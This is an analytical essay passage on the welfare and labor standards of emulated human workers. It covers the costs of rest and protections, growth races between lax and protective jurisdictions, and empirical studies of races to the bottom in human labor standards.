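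We also can't learn from human studies what happens when a worker has no need to recover. UVA Darden's *Time to Get Some Rest* recommends starting and ending the day at full intensity and taking it easier in the middle, where the job allows it, in contrast to workers who start slowly, perhaps because they slept badly or never had a break after the last project. An employer can avoid tired starts by running every copy of an emulation from the same rested state, as in Shulman's method. Sixteen hours of rest before that state is saved, spread over 1,000 eight-hour shifts, add only 0.002 units to the cost of an hour's work. The usual business case for rest therefore mostly disappears for the short-lived copies that Hanson expects to do most jobs.

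That case still holds where a worker has to remember the previous day. Even then, an employer with many similar posts could keep one worker running permanently, let it learn about the customers, and copy it each morning. With one permanent worker for every 100 short-lived copies, the average cost is 1.02 units an hour, although the employer loses whatever the copies learned. A lawyer with her own clients or a long case would still need continuity, and rest would be worth more in such work.

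Lower turnover also saves less than it would in a firm with human workers. Training adds only 0.01 units an hour to the employer's costs in the original wage example, so if good treatment made every worker stay twice as long, the employer would save 0.005 units an hour.

Loyalty could be worth much more. The 30 percent reserve adds 3.43 units to the cost of an eight-hour shift, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one 3,430-unit act of sabotage in every thousand shifts. Running one emulation for about 143 days costs the same amount. A resentful worker with access to client files could easily do that much damage. But an owner might get the same loyalty more cheaply by choosing docile people to copy or by altering its existing workers.

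Employers would also have to offer better terms if every capable worker refused worse ones. Another reader of *Superintelligence 18* suggested that employers could find exceptions among egoists who do not identify with their copies and so ask for hardly any assurances about what happens to those copies. If only the best clan refused worse terms, its estimated lead of 3.5 percent would offset roughly the 17 minutes of idling.

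### Would the most productive mood be a happy one?

Long hours would be less of a hardship if the work were enjoyable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging whether it would be by imagining ourselves in the worker's place. Someone could adjust an emulation's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. In an unregulated market, investors seeking the highest return would choose whichever mood gets the most work done.

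Surveys find that most people are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom considers this weak evidence that moderate happiness would remain useful to minds like ours, since a disposition that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna need not suit modified emulations in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed others that a person was healthy and well regarded. If so, humans may be more cheerful than their work requires, and the most productive attitude in most jobs could be a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes.

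To show how bad this could be, he describes someone running in pain on a steep treadmill, whose next break is more than 49 years away and will be death. He also says that if workers do most jobs best in a state of joyful eagerness, the emulated economy could be "quite paradisiacal". He claims only that nobody knows which case is right.

Keeping workers happy therefore reduces output by the difference between the most productive mood and the most productive pleasant one. That difference could be zero. But if anxious workers got 5 percent more done, it would exceed the best clan's whole lead over the runner-up. In Hanson's scenario, employers would mostly copy people who already like working long hours, so a pleasant mood is more likely to be the most productive one at first, but owners could still experiment with other moods.

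Given this uncertainty, Bostrom sees great value in keeping someone able to intervene, and he thinks workers might need a way to choose death if life became permanently worse than not existing. Such a right has the advantage of costing an employer almost nothing unless its workers no longer want to live.

### The case that good lives are cheap

Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, argues that a civilization that cares about welfare need not lose to one that doesn't. He imagines a race to settle the universe between the Eudaimonians, who want to fill it with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can send the same probes as the Locusts, with an added instruction to start producing welfare once the race is over. In his example, the instruction takes up perhaps a billionth of a probe's storage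 and slows its journey by a trillionth, so the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts have traveled ten billion light-years.

The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Without this limit, even that delay would be fatal, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Hanson agreed in the comments that the strategy could work for a civilization patient enough to first compete as hard as its rivals, though he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

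The Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts by behaving just like them until the race is over, postponing nearly all the welfare until then. That might do little harm in space. When a reader asked whether the probes could suffer, Shulman replied that they would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. In an emulated economy, most of the hardware runs workers, so any welfare that employers postpone is the workers' own. The argument supports storing workers now and reviving them in comfort later better than it supports giving them shorter hours.

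Shulman and Bostrom consider a split of resources in which humans get 0.01 percent and digital minds get the rest. They suggest that ordinary humans might find this 90 percent as desirable as getting everything, given how much wealth digital minds could create. Such a small share is enough because it goes to relatively few people. But there would be many emulated workers, and if employers gave up 0.01 percent of total running time as leisure and divided it equally, each worker would get about nine seconds a day.

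A society could still be much more generous than that. If every employer switched from copies that end to workers who rest for sixteen hours a day, the same hardware would produce a third as much. An economy that doubles every month would make up the difference in about seven weeks, provided that the switch did not slow its growth.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, is less confident that good lives would last. People value humor, love, games, art, friendship and parenting for their own sake, but they evolved these tastes because the tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The tastes may not keep helping. In a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the most successful way of life is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". The workers might still be conscious, but their lives would lack most of what makes life good. Joyful eagerness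 would not fully resolve this worry, since a worker could enjoy all of its work and still have no friends.

Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on display to preserve art and play among emulations. An emulation that has time to write poetry shows that it has ability to spare, much as a peacock does with its tail. First, though, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and copying does not require a mate. Second, auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to expensive watches. Third, some displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving. The second reason is especially strong for emulated workers, because an employer can test a copy before hiring it.

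He presents all this as a possibility, not a forecast. It requires only that the activities people value cost more than they return, as the leisure in the table would for most short-lived copies.

### Who has a margin to spend?

Even if a whole society can afford good treatment, a single seller may not be able to. Suppose one jurisdiction sells the work of short-lived copies at 1.21 units an hour, and its customers respond to price as strongly as in the earlier example, with an elasticity of 10. Pleasant surroundings would raise its price by less than 1 percent and reduce its sales by about 8 percent. The 17 minutes of idling would reduce sales by about a quarter, and the 30 percent reserve would reduce them by 95 percent. With sixteen hours of rest, the jurisdiction would keep about six of every 100,000 sales.

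Bostrom expects the same thing to happen to any local power that sacrifices output to promote good lives. He adds that such a power might abandon its policies before it had lost anything, because it could foresee the loss.

He also distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group can lose its resources and die out, or keep them and become a shrinking share of a growing world. Which of these happens to an emulation would depend largely on what it owns. A worker who lives on wages has to match its rivals' price. An emulation that owns its hardware and has enough capital to power it does not have to sell anything, so it can spend sixteen hours a day on a virtual beach while more efficient minds multiply. Bostrom questions whether it could keep its property in the long run, since much more powerful rivals might seize the property or influence a government to change the law in their favor.

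## Could a jurisdiction that refuses protections outgrow the others?

Those rivals' power would depend on how much faster they grew. In the economy that Hanson described to io9, which could double every month, even small gains in efficiency would displace older methods. He expected stronger selection than in our own economy against jurisdictions whose rules put them at a disadvantage. This can happen without any government planning it, because investors build hardware where it earns the most, and the places they choose make up a larger share of the world economy each month.

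Shulman extends the argument to military power. He thinks that if economies double every few weeks, a nation whose workers accept deletion could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military strength, provided other countries lacked or banned such workers. Other governments might drop their rules to prevent this. If they didn't, the leading nation could spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary, and with a large enough lead it could disarm every other country.

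Farming may have spread in a similar way. As Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land. They could therefore support more people, and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. On this reading, a worse way of life replaced a better one over thousands of years because it supported more people.

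### A growth race

The following model is an invented illustration, which neither Hanson nor Shulman uses. Two jurisdictions start with the same amount of hardware and spend their output on building more. Protections in one of them absorb a share k of its growth. By the time the lax economy has doubled n times, the protected one has doubled only (1 − k) × n times, so:

protected size ÷ lax size = 2^(−k × n)

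The last column of the table instead starts with the lax jurisdiction at only 1 percent of world output and protections everywhere else.

| k | Protected size after 12 doublings | Protected size after 120 doublings | Doublings until a lax 1% becomes half the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 44% | 663 |
| 10% | 44% | 1/4096 | 66 |
| Two thirds | 1/256 | Less than 1 part in 10^24 | 10 |

If economies double monthly, 12 doublings take a year and 120 take ten, so the 120-doubling column covers a much longer period than Hanson's emulation era of a year or two. With k at 10 percent, a lax jurisdiction that started with 1 percent of world output would have only about 5 percent after two years. For it to reach half by then, k would have to be about 28 percent. The model therefore supports Hanson and Shulman for protections that take up a lot of running time, but hardly at all for those that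 take up little.

Hanson predicted that a few places would soon dominate, but he assumed that the rest would be slow to adopt emulations. If the others barely grew, a place with 1 percent of world output would overtake all of them combined in less than seven months. Starting late sets a jurisdiction back much more than a moderate protection does. With k at 10 percent, a protective jurisdiction that began three months before its lax rival would stay ahead for 27 months after the rival began.

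How long a government has to react also depends on how fast economies double. Countries today double their output roughly every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on economic competition after AI can do all human work. At that pace 12 doublings take 360 years, which may be one reason costly rules last so long. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict tightly although he thinks they would be more competitive if they didn't. Forethought guesses that physical capital might at first double about once a year after full automation, though a later note allows for faster growth. If emulated economies also doubled yearly, lax jurisdictions that started with 1 percent of the world economy would take 66 years to reach half of it with k at 10 percent.

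### Who pays for the protection?

How much a protection slows growth depends on whether its cost comes out of consumption or investment. Suppose an economy invests 60 percent of its output, its owners consume the other 40 percent, and a protection costs 10 percent of output. If the owners pay for the protection by consuming less, growth does not slow. If consumption and investment shrink in the same proportion, growth slows by 10 percent. If the whole cost comes out of investment, growth slows by about 17 percent.

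Sixteen hours of daily rest would reduce output by two thirds, which is more than these owners consume. Even if they consumed nothing, investment would fall from 60 to 33, and k would be 44 percent.

Owners who dislike paying can build their next machines abroad, so keeping k low requires either owners who want to stay or a tax on something they can't take with them. But the model makes the extreme assumption that nobody in the lax jurisdiction consumes anything that could have bought hardware. If owners there spent a tenth of their output on luxuries, they would slow their own growth as much as a protection with k at 10 percent would.

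### When the gap stops widening

The model also assumes that hardware can keep doubling. If each jurisdiction instead has enough land and energy for only 12 doublings, then with k at 10 percent, the lax economy reaches its limit after 12 months and the protected one after a little over 13. After that they run the same number of machines, and the protected economy produces less only because its workers spend some of their time on other things. With k at two thirds, the protected economy takes three years to reach its limit. Its hardware falls to 1/256 of its rival's in the twelfth month and then catches up, but its output remains a third of its rival's.

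A temporary lead could still become permanent if there were unclaimed resources. Forethought points out that only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and that a country could use a temporary lead to claim much of the rest. If the two economies divided that energy in proportion to their size in the twelfth month, the protected economy would get 30 percent if k is 10 percent, and 0.4 percent if k is two thirds. Forethought leaves open whether a leader could take more than its proportional share.

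New ideas may spread from the leader as well. Forethought considers this the most convincing objection to its own argument, because followers can copy what a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. If growth came entirely from ideas, and the protected economy adopted each one two months late, it would stay at a quarter of the leader's size. Copying helps much less when growth comes from building hardware, because a follower still has to build the machines.

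Some of the leader's discoveries would come from experiments that a protective jurisdiction forbids, such as training millions of copies and deleting the failures. Shulman expects some of the resulting methods to work only on the emulation used in the experiment, and others to work on unrelated emulations too. A protective jurisdiction could import the more general methods without deleting anyone itself, but it would still benefit from deletions elsewhere.

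Forethought thinks the leader would need a large government effort to keep its discoveries to itself, because its own companies would want to sell their products abroad. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* at LessWrong, a discussion site, replied that leaks would fall sharply once AIs did all the sensitive work. The reader added that even a small nation with a long head start could then outgrow everyone else unless others attacked or embargoed it. This argument is more plausible for obedient software than for emulated humans. A mistreated emulation has a reason to leak what it knows, and a thief who steals a trained worker gets the training too.

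Residents of the jurisdiction with protections could also invest their savings in the lax one. Their wealth could then grow as fast as the lax economy, even if output at home fell behind. But they would be profiting from treatment their own law forbids, and the lax government could confiscate their shares. Banning such investments would avoid both problems, but residents' wealth would grow more slowly.

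### When larger economies grow faster

Two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger one pulls ahead. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years partly because rising output increased labor, capital and technology together. In rich countries, higher output no longer leads to larger families. Emulations would restore the link between output and population, because a factory could turn output directly into more workers.

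Forethought, in an essay that Davidson also wrote, represents accelerating growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − a × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is time, and a is a constant that sets the pace. Suppose two economies follow this equation, and one starts 10 percent smaller. The smaller economy will be 47 percent of the larger one's size when the larger has grown tenfold, and 8 percent when it has grown a hundredfold. A protection that caused a single early setback could therefore cause a widening gap, even if it never slowed growth again. The equation cannot hold for long, because it eventually predicts infinite output. Forethought calls its analysis speculative and notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

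Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy, so Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need over half of world output to outgrow the rest. This could favor protection. If protective jurisdictions had three quarters of world output, traded with one another and shut out the lax quarter, then under the equation they would pull ahead for any k below two thirds. Stopping trade suddenly would reduce output. Forethought imagines it falling to a third of its previous level, a loss that an economy doubling every month would make up in about seven weeks.

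A lax jurisdiction might reach half of world output if it had emulations first. Forethought says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 percent to 70. Assadi gives a larger rise for Britain, from 1 percent to 15, and suggests that the next such change might take a country from 15 percent to 95. The 95 percent figure seems too high for a similar acceleration. On his figures, Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, and the same increase would take a country from 15 percent to about 76. Britain also lost its lead once other countries industrialized.

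A jurisdiction that gets ahead by dropping one protection can lose to a neighbor that drops two. Forethought describes a similar risk using 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology, or a single government over the whole bloc, could prevent a second split.

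### Does a smaller share matter?

A jurisdiction can lose most of its share of world output while becoming much richer. In the first model, with k at 10 percent, the protected economy grows about 1,780-fold in a year while its rival grows 4,096-fold. Even with k at two thirds, it grows 16-fold. If the jurisdiction limits copying and nobody threatens its property, its residents may have little reason to object to its smaller share.

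Fast growth abroad could still hurt emulated workers in a protective jurisdiction by raising prices. If foreigners can buy local land, energy and machines, their demand raises what local workers pay for hardware. An emulation that owns its machine is safe from this, but one that rents may not be. The jurisdiction could reserve some hardware for residents, though local owners would lose the income from renting it to foreigners.

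Bostrom thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if nobody lost any property, because competitors who care only about growth would use up resources that could have supported good lives. The loss would be greater for the world than for the jurisdiction. He also acknowledges that such competitors could be useful neighbors if they added more to the total than they took.

A jurisdiction can keep its borders secure without matching its rivals' output. Assadi puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than an economy of that size would suggest. A lax rival that started at the same size as the protected jurisdiction would have to double 43 times to become 20 times as large if k is 10 percent, but fewer than seven times if k is two thirds. New technology could matter more than this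 difference in growth. Assadi notes that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might be able to conquer the world without being any richer.

Nuclear weapons might also fail to deter an attacker who doesn't mind heavy losses. If a superorganism lost 90 percent of its members, as in the war that Shulman imagines, it could replace them on new hardware, partly with resources taken from the loser. If it doubled every month, it would regain its old size in just over three months. To deter it, a defender would have to threaten the factories and saved files that make replacement possible. Hanson's doubts about how common such loyalty would be apply here too, since a lax jurisdiction full of workers who wanted to live would have much more to fear from a war.

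A jurisdiction that protects its workers may not have to fight alone. Bostrom doubts that a war over resources would set everyone who values good lives against everyone who doesn't. He expects mixed and shifting alliances, in which some of the less competitive parties could bargain for a place in the winning coalition. If members could make permanent commitments, perhaps by letting others inspect their minds, the jurisdiction might keep its place after the war. Joining early would help, because the jurisdiction would still have something to offer.

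### Postponing good treatment

A jurisdiction could also put off spending on welfare until it no longer had to compete, as the Eudaimonians did in the race to settle the universe. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a more general reason to expect this to work in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), where he argues that natural selection favors patience rather than selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources first, whatever they plan to do with them, and patient investors end up with more wealth.

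Christiano says history has not worked like this, because animals rarely plan for distant outcomes, and because children and new employees don't reliably share the values of the people they replace. Emulations would pass on their values more reliably, since each copy starts with its original's values. But they would plan no better than humans do, at least at first.

In the comments, one reader worried that planners with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among other kinds of minds. Christiano admitted that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle this, but put the chance below 90 percent.

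Assadi adds that a patient group's defenses must eventually become strong enough that it can stop competing. Otherwise it will always have the same reason to postpone welfare. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists objections to a later version of Christiano's argument, which assumes that a group can copy whatever strategy gains its rivals lasting influence. One objection is that people want many things besides long-term influence, including to stay alive. This is a serious problem for emulated workers, who would have to give up their own rest, and perhaps their lives, so that others could live well.

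Suppose a jurisdiction postpones all rest for a year while its hardware doubles every month. Each machine runs one eight-hour copy after another at human speed, and the employer stores every copy when it finishes. At the end of the year there are about 132 stored copies for each machine. Giving each copy the sixteen hours of rest it missed would occupy all the hardware for a little under three months. Waiting another month would double the number of machines but also roughly double the number of copies, so the missed rest would take about as long to provide.

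Postponing protections therefore doesn't make the debt to these workers any easier to pay. It does leave more hardware for whoever lives afterwards, which is why it appeals to people who care mainly about the long run. But about half of the unprotected work happens in the last month before protections begin, so each extra month of waiting adds about as many badly treated workers as all the earlier months combined.

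Even a very patient government would have little reason to postpone requiring the final save. The save costs about 1 percent as much as an eight-hour task, and requiring it would leave the economy about 8 percent smaller after a year. Without the requirement, employers would delete more than half a million copies for every machine the jurisdiction started with, and no amount of later wealth could compensate those workers.

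## Do countries undercut each other's labor standards in practice?

A government that required the final save might drop the rule if it saw neighbors without one winning business. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, trace this argument to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who made it in 1788. Researchers could not test it properly until the mid-2000s, when they began to collect yearly data on how well countries respect workers' rights. Studies of human workers disagree, partly because some look at competition for investment and others at competition for exports.

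### How researchers look for a race

Most of these studies use spatial estimation, which need not involve distance. For each country, the researcher averages the labor standards of all the other countries, giving more weight to the more important rivals, and then asks whether the country's own standard moves with that average:

own standard = ρ × weighted average of rivals' standards + other influences

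Suppose a country has three rivals with scores of 30, 20 and 10, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their weighted average is 23. If the first rival's score falls to 26, the average falls to 21, and a ρ of 0.4 predicts that the country's own score will fall by 0.8.

A positive ρ means that standards move together, which is not enough to prove a race. A recession or a change in political fashion could lower standards in many countries at once. Workers could also see better conditions abroad and demand the same, which would make ρ positive while standards rose. And because each country also influences its rivals, researchers have to find a change in the rivals' standards that the country did not cause, such as one brought about by a change of government abroad.

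Comparing countries only within the same year would remove any shared trend, but it creates a false pattern in which stricter countries have laxer rivals. If three countries score 30, 20 and 10, their rivals' average scores are 15, 20 and 25, respectively. This happens simply because each country's own score is left out of its rivals' average. Researchers therefore tend to control for a steady trend or for periods of several years, which can leave some shared movement in the data.

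### Competition for investment

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, applied this method to 135 countries over 17 years. They found that countries tended to cut their labor standards when other countries did. The pattern was clearer in enforcement than in law, and strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

An earlier draft, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, estimates the size of the effect across 148 countries. It uses an index of union rights based on 37 kinds of violation and weights each rival by the size of its economy. If all other countries lower their scores by one point, a country lowers its own by 0.41 points. A typical fall of 2.4 points in the rivals' average goes with a fall of about one point at home, or 3.8 percent of the mean score. For enforcement alone, the figure is 3 percent.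 The effect on laws is too weak to distinguish from zero with these weights.

Enforcement and laws both declined over the period, so a shared trend alone should have produced similar estimates for the two. The difference between them is some evidence of real competition. But the draft's numbers also imply that a shared decline would grow implausibly fast. About 75 percent of each year's score carries over to the next, and if every country also responds by 0.41, a shared one-point fall grows by 27 percent a year and reaches almost 11 points after a decade. The 0.41 probably includes some movement that countries share for other reasons. When the two economists controlled for each year separately, the estimate became -5.8, which they attribute to the averaging problem described above.

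Earlier studies reviewed in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren 2021) disagree about whether weaker labor standards attract investment. The best evidence that they do comes from *A Race to the Bottom?* (Olney 2013), which covers 26 rich and middle-income countries from 1985 to 2007. Olney compared how strictly each country regulated firing and temporary work, on a scale from 0 to 6, with the sales of American companies' foreign affiliates. He separated those sales by destination, because a factory that serves local customers has to stay near them, while one that ships its goods back to America could be almost anywhere.

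| Where the affiliate sells | Rise in sales after a 1% cut in protection | Same, using political changes to isolate the cause |
|---|---|---|
| In the host country | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| In other foreign countries | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Back in the United States | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The investment that is easiest to move responds most. Sales also responded strongly in industries that use a lot of labor, such as machinery and professional services, but Olney found no reliable effect in industries that use little labor, such as food and chemicals. Olney could control for each year separately in this part of the study because it doesn't use an average of rivals.

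His evidence that governments undercut each other is weaker, and I trust the direction of the result more than its size. In his basic estimates, a 1 percent fall in the rivals' average protection leads a country to cut its own by 1.1 to 1.8 percent. If every government responded like that, each round of cuts would be larger than the last. But average protection in the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries he studied, fell only from 2.45 to 2.04 in 22 years, and France and New Zealand tightened their rules. When Olney controlled for five-year periods instead of decades, the response fell to between 0.5 and 1.1 percent.

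### Competition for exports

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi think the earlier studies measured rivalry too crudely. The broadest trade categories group wood with steel, so they treat countries that export these products as rivals even though they hardly compete. Competitive pressure can also be unequal, since Cambodia has more reason to watch China than the reverse. Finally, a race to the bottom means that governments lower their standards in response to rivals lowering theirs, so cases where rivals improved should not count as evidence for it.

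They therefore weighted rivals by how similar their exports were and how much of the same products they sold, and kept only the cases where rivals' standards had fallen overall. One data set covers union rights in 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, and the other covers 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. A race would make the coefficient on rivals' standards positive. In the older data it is 0.004 or 0.001, depending on whether the model includes the country's own standard in the previous year, with standard errors of about 0.025. In the newer data it is -0.025 or -0.049, with standard errors of 0.060 and 0.094. None of these can be told apart from zero. (They also can't be compared directly with the 0.41 above, because the weights here do not add up to one.)

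The result held in nearly all of their checks. The exception was a model using the ten broadest product categories, which gave a weakly significant positive result in the newer data. They also looked for a milder effect, in which governments delay improving labor standards until their rivals improve theirs, and found no sign of it.

This is the most careful of the studies, but it does not refute Olney. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi acknowledge that they did not examine competition for investment, or wages, hours and safety. An employer of emulated workers could compete both by moving its hardware to another country and by selling finished work across a border.

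### Why globalization could go either way

In Im and McLaren's model, multinational firms choose where to set up, and once a firm has paid to do so, it has a surplus to divide with its workers. Each government sets the workers' share in advance through its laws on collective bargaining. A larger share raises local incomes but drives some firms elsewhere.

If moving work abroad becomes cheaper, the gain from strong bargaining rights and the cost of losing firms rise in the same proportion, so governments leave their laws alone. But if the number of possible host countries keeps growing, the workers' share falls towards zero, because a small increase in one country drives almost all the firms to its many rivals. For a country too small to affect the world market, their model simplifies to roughly:

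workers' share = D ÷ (N × S)

Here N is the number of host countries, S is the surplus per firm, and D is how widely a firm's set-up cost varies between countries for reasons specific to that firm. If S is 100, D is 50 and N is 10, workers get 5 percent. If N rises to 100, they get 0.5 percent. If N stays at 10 but D falls to 1, they get 0.1 percent. Im and McLaren included D because without it a tiny change in policy would win or lose all the world's investment. Contract drafting by emulations looks uncomfortably close to the case where D is zero.

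Their tests, on data from 1985 to 2002, found no robust effect of foreign investment on labor rights. Rights weakened in most places while investment grew, but they did not weaken more where investment grew more. The authors call this work preliminary, and its main test of cause and effect has almost no power because it relies on an outside source of variation in investment that predicted investment very poorly, with an F statistic of 0.16, when economists usually want at least 10. In a stronger version of the test, investment surprisingly went with better rights in countries whose competitors were nearby and with worse rights in countries whose competitors were far away.

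Economic ties with developing countries have also helped to raise working conditions in some cases, according to SciPod's account of more recent work by Wagner and Raess and a 2024 follow-up.

### Why human standards have not collapsed

Labor standards have fallen in many countries but have not collapsed. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not investigate why export competition didn't start a race to the bottom, but they suggest that domestic politics may get in the way, or that some governments respond to cheap rivals by moving upmarket. Other factors may also limit undercutting. Workers differ from place to place and cannot easily move. Firms depend on local skills and infrastructure, and labor is only part of what they pay for. Voters also resist losing protections they already have.

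### Would a different workforce still be an advantage?

In the draft by Davies and Vadlamannati, countries with strong standards reacted only a little to countries with weak ones, and countries with weak standards did not react to those with strong ones. This is probably because the two groups compete for different kinds of investment. A firm that needs experienced engineers, for example, gains little by investing in a country that has only cheap unskilled labor.

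Emulated labor removes this brake almost completely, because every jurisdiction can run copies of the same engineer. The best clan in a trade may still be 3.5 percent more productive than the next, but employers can hire its members in any jurisdiction.

How quickly workers can move depends on whether they are interchangeable. Suppose a saved emulation takes up a petabyte and a line carries 100 gigabits a second, so that sending one file takes about 22 hours. An employer who uses short-lived copies needs to send only that one file and can make a million copies at the other end. Sending a million long-lived workers with different memories would take 2,500 years on the same line, or two and a half years on a thousand lines. The employer could instead ship storage drives or send only the differences between copies, so transfer time would delay a move more often than prevent it, but it still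 gives long-lived workers some protection that short-lived copies lack.

Easy movement could also help workers. Few humans can emigrate whenever a neighboring country offers better conditions, but an emulation with the right to leave could move within a day if the other jurisdiction admitted it and it could pay for a machine there.

### Do data centers and energy tie employers down?

The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that calls the race to the bottom a myth, points out that companies invest mostly in relatively wealthy countries. Skilled workers, ports and reliable courts presumably explain much of this. An emulation takes its skills along when it moves, but it still needs a machine, a building and a power supply to run.

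Suppose buying the machine accounts for 60 percent of an emulation's running cost, and energy and cooling for the other 40. If we ignore training costs, short-lived copies abroad sell an hour of work for 1 unit. If a jurisdiction then imposes the 30 percent reserve, each machine there earns 0.70 units for every hour it runs and costs 0.40 to power and cool, so an owner who has already bought the machine will keep using it. Under a rule of sixteen hours' daily rest, the machine would earn only 0.33 units, and the owner would switch it off or run other software on it.

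A jurisdiction can therefore require quite expensive protections at existing data centers, but only until the machines wear out, since the owners will install the replacements elsewhere. In an economy that doubles every month, a jurisdiction that stopped building would soon have a negligible share of the world's hardware. Investors who expected these protections might never build there.

A lasting advantage in energy would help more. If one jurisdiction can supply energy and cooling at half the usual price, its running cost falls to 0.80 units. It could then give workers 20 percent of their running time and still match the foreign price. With free power, it could give them 40 percent. But power plant owners would rather keep the savings as profit, so the government would have to own the plants or tax them. It could do so without driving the plants abroad if they depended on a local river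 or windy coast.

This brake would be strongest if good sites for power and cooling were scarce everywhere, because firms that left one jurisdiction would struggle to find room in another. It would be weakest if machines could run cheaply in any desert with solar panels.

### Could nearby partners hold a firm in place?

Olney's figures suggest that firms put up with stricter rules when they need to be near their customers. Fast emulations would need to be very near indeed. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the greatest distance at which a worker can get a reply within a tenth of a subjective second is:

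| Speed (multiple of human) | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 km |
| 100 | 100 km |
| 1,000 | 10 km |
| 1,000,000 | 10 m |

Workers running at a thousand times human speed who need to talk constantly would have to share a city. A firm that left to escape a 5 percent cost would lose that constant contact with its suppliers, lawyers and clients until they moved too, and none of them would want to go first. A successful city might therefore keep protections that would deter firms from moving to a new one. This is probably the best reason to expect some local protections to last.

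Firms could still move together if a lax jurisdiction paid a few large ones to go first, or if one clan organized the move for all its members. New firms would also choose between cities, and if the economy doubled every month, firms less than a month old would make up about half of it. The old city could therefore keep its existing firms and still lose most of the growth.

### When labor is nearly the whole cost

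Olney found the weakest response in industries that depend least on labor. The 30 percent reserve would raise the price of a short-lived copy's work by 35 percent. If that work made up a fifth of a product's cost, the product's price would rise by 7 percent, and an employer might not think it worth moving a factory to avoid that increase.

Emulations that control mining equipment or warehouse robots would have the same protection against undercutting, since land, materials and machinery would make up most of the cost. But for contracts, code and other work that consists mainly of thinking, running the emulation is almost the only cost. Foreign suppliers can also deliver these products most easily, so the emulations that produce them would lose both protections.

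### Would anyone vote for the workers?

In the 2011 draft, democracies and left-leaning governments tended to have stronger labor rights. This fits the idea that voters resist cuts, but voter resistance cannot be the whole explanation, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also found no race to the bottom when they left democracies out of their sample.

Emulated workers might have no vote, and a copy that lives for eight hours would rarely be alive on election day. They would then depend on human voters. Some humans would support labor protections for them out of conscience, and others out of self-interest, since a human contract lawyer gains when her emulated competitors become more expensive. But the same protections would reduce the income of humans who live on investments in emulated labor. These investors might be a majority if, as Hanson hopes, people buy such investments in advance.

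Elections would also come too late to stop a fast decline in labor standards. If the economy doubles every month, it doubles 48 times in a four-year term. Voters could protect emulations better by writing the main protections into a constitution before emulations arrive, since a government under pressure from investors would find constitutional protections harder to repeal.

### How far the human evidence carries over

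None of these studies observed workers who could be copied, so their null results offer little reassurance about emulations. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no race to the bottom among countries where most of the usual constraints on undercutting were working, which doesn't show that standards would hold without those constraints.

Olney's comparisons carry over better, because they show that the effect grows as business becomes more mobile and more labor-intensive, and much emulated work would be very high in both. On his larger estimate for the most mobile investment, halving a country's employment protection would raise affiliate sales about fivefold. The response could be greater still for emulated contract drafting, but the estimate comes from mostly modest changes to firing rules and can't support a prediction of a particular number of lost jobs. The modest effects Olney found in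 less mobile and less labor-intensive business may be a better guide for a fast team tied to its city or an emulation running a mine.

The finding about enforcement may apply best to emulated workers, because it depends on what governments want, not on what kind of workers they have. In the draft by Davies and Vadlamannati, countries that had ratified the main international conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices. A jurisdiction under pressure could likewise keep a law requiring final saves but stop checking whether employers make them.

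## Can buyers and ports raise standards beyond their own borders?

A government that had stopped checking on final saves might start again if its best foreign customers insisted. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade often strengthens regulation in this way. His best-known example is car exhaust. Californians buy so many cars that manufacturers elsewhere adapted their plants to meet the state's emission limits. Building one kind of car is cheaper than building two, so they often sold the cleaner cars in other places too. When firms spread a strict standard because they want access to the market that requires it, this is called the California effect.

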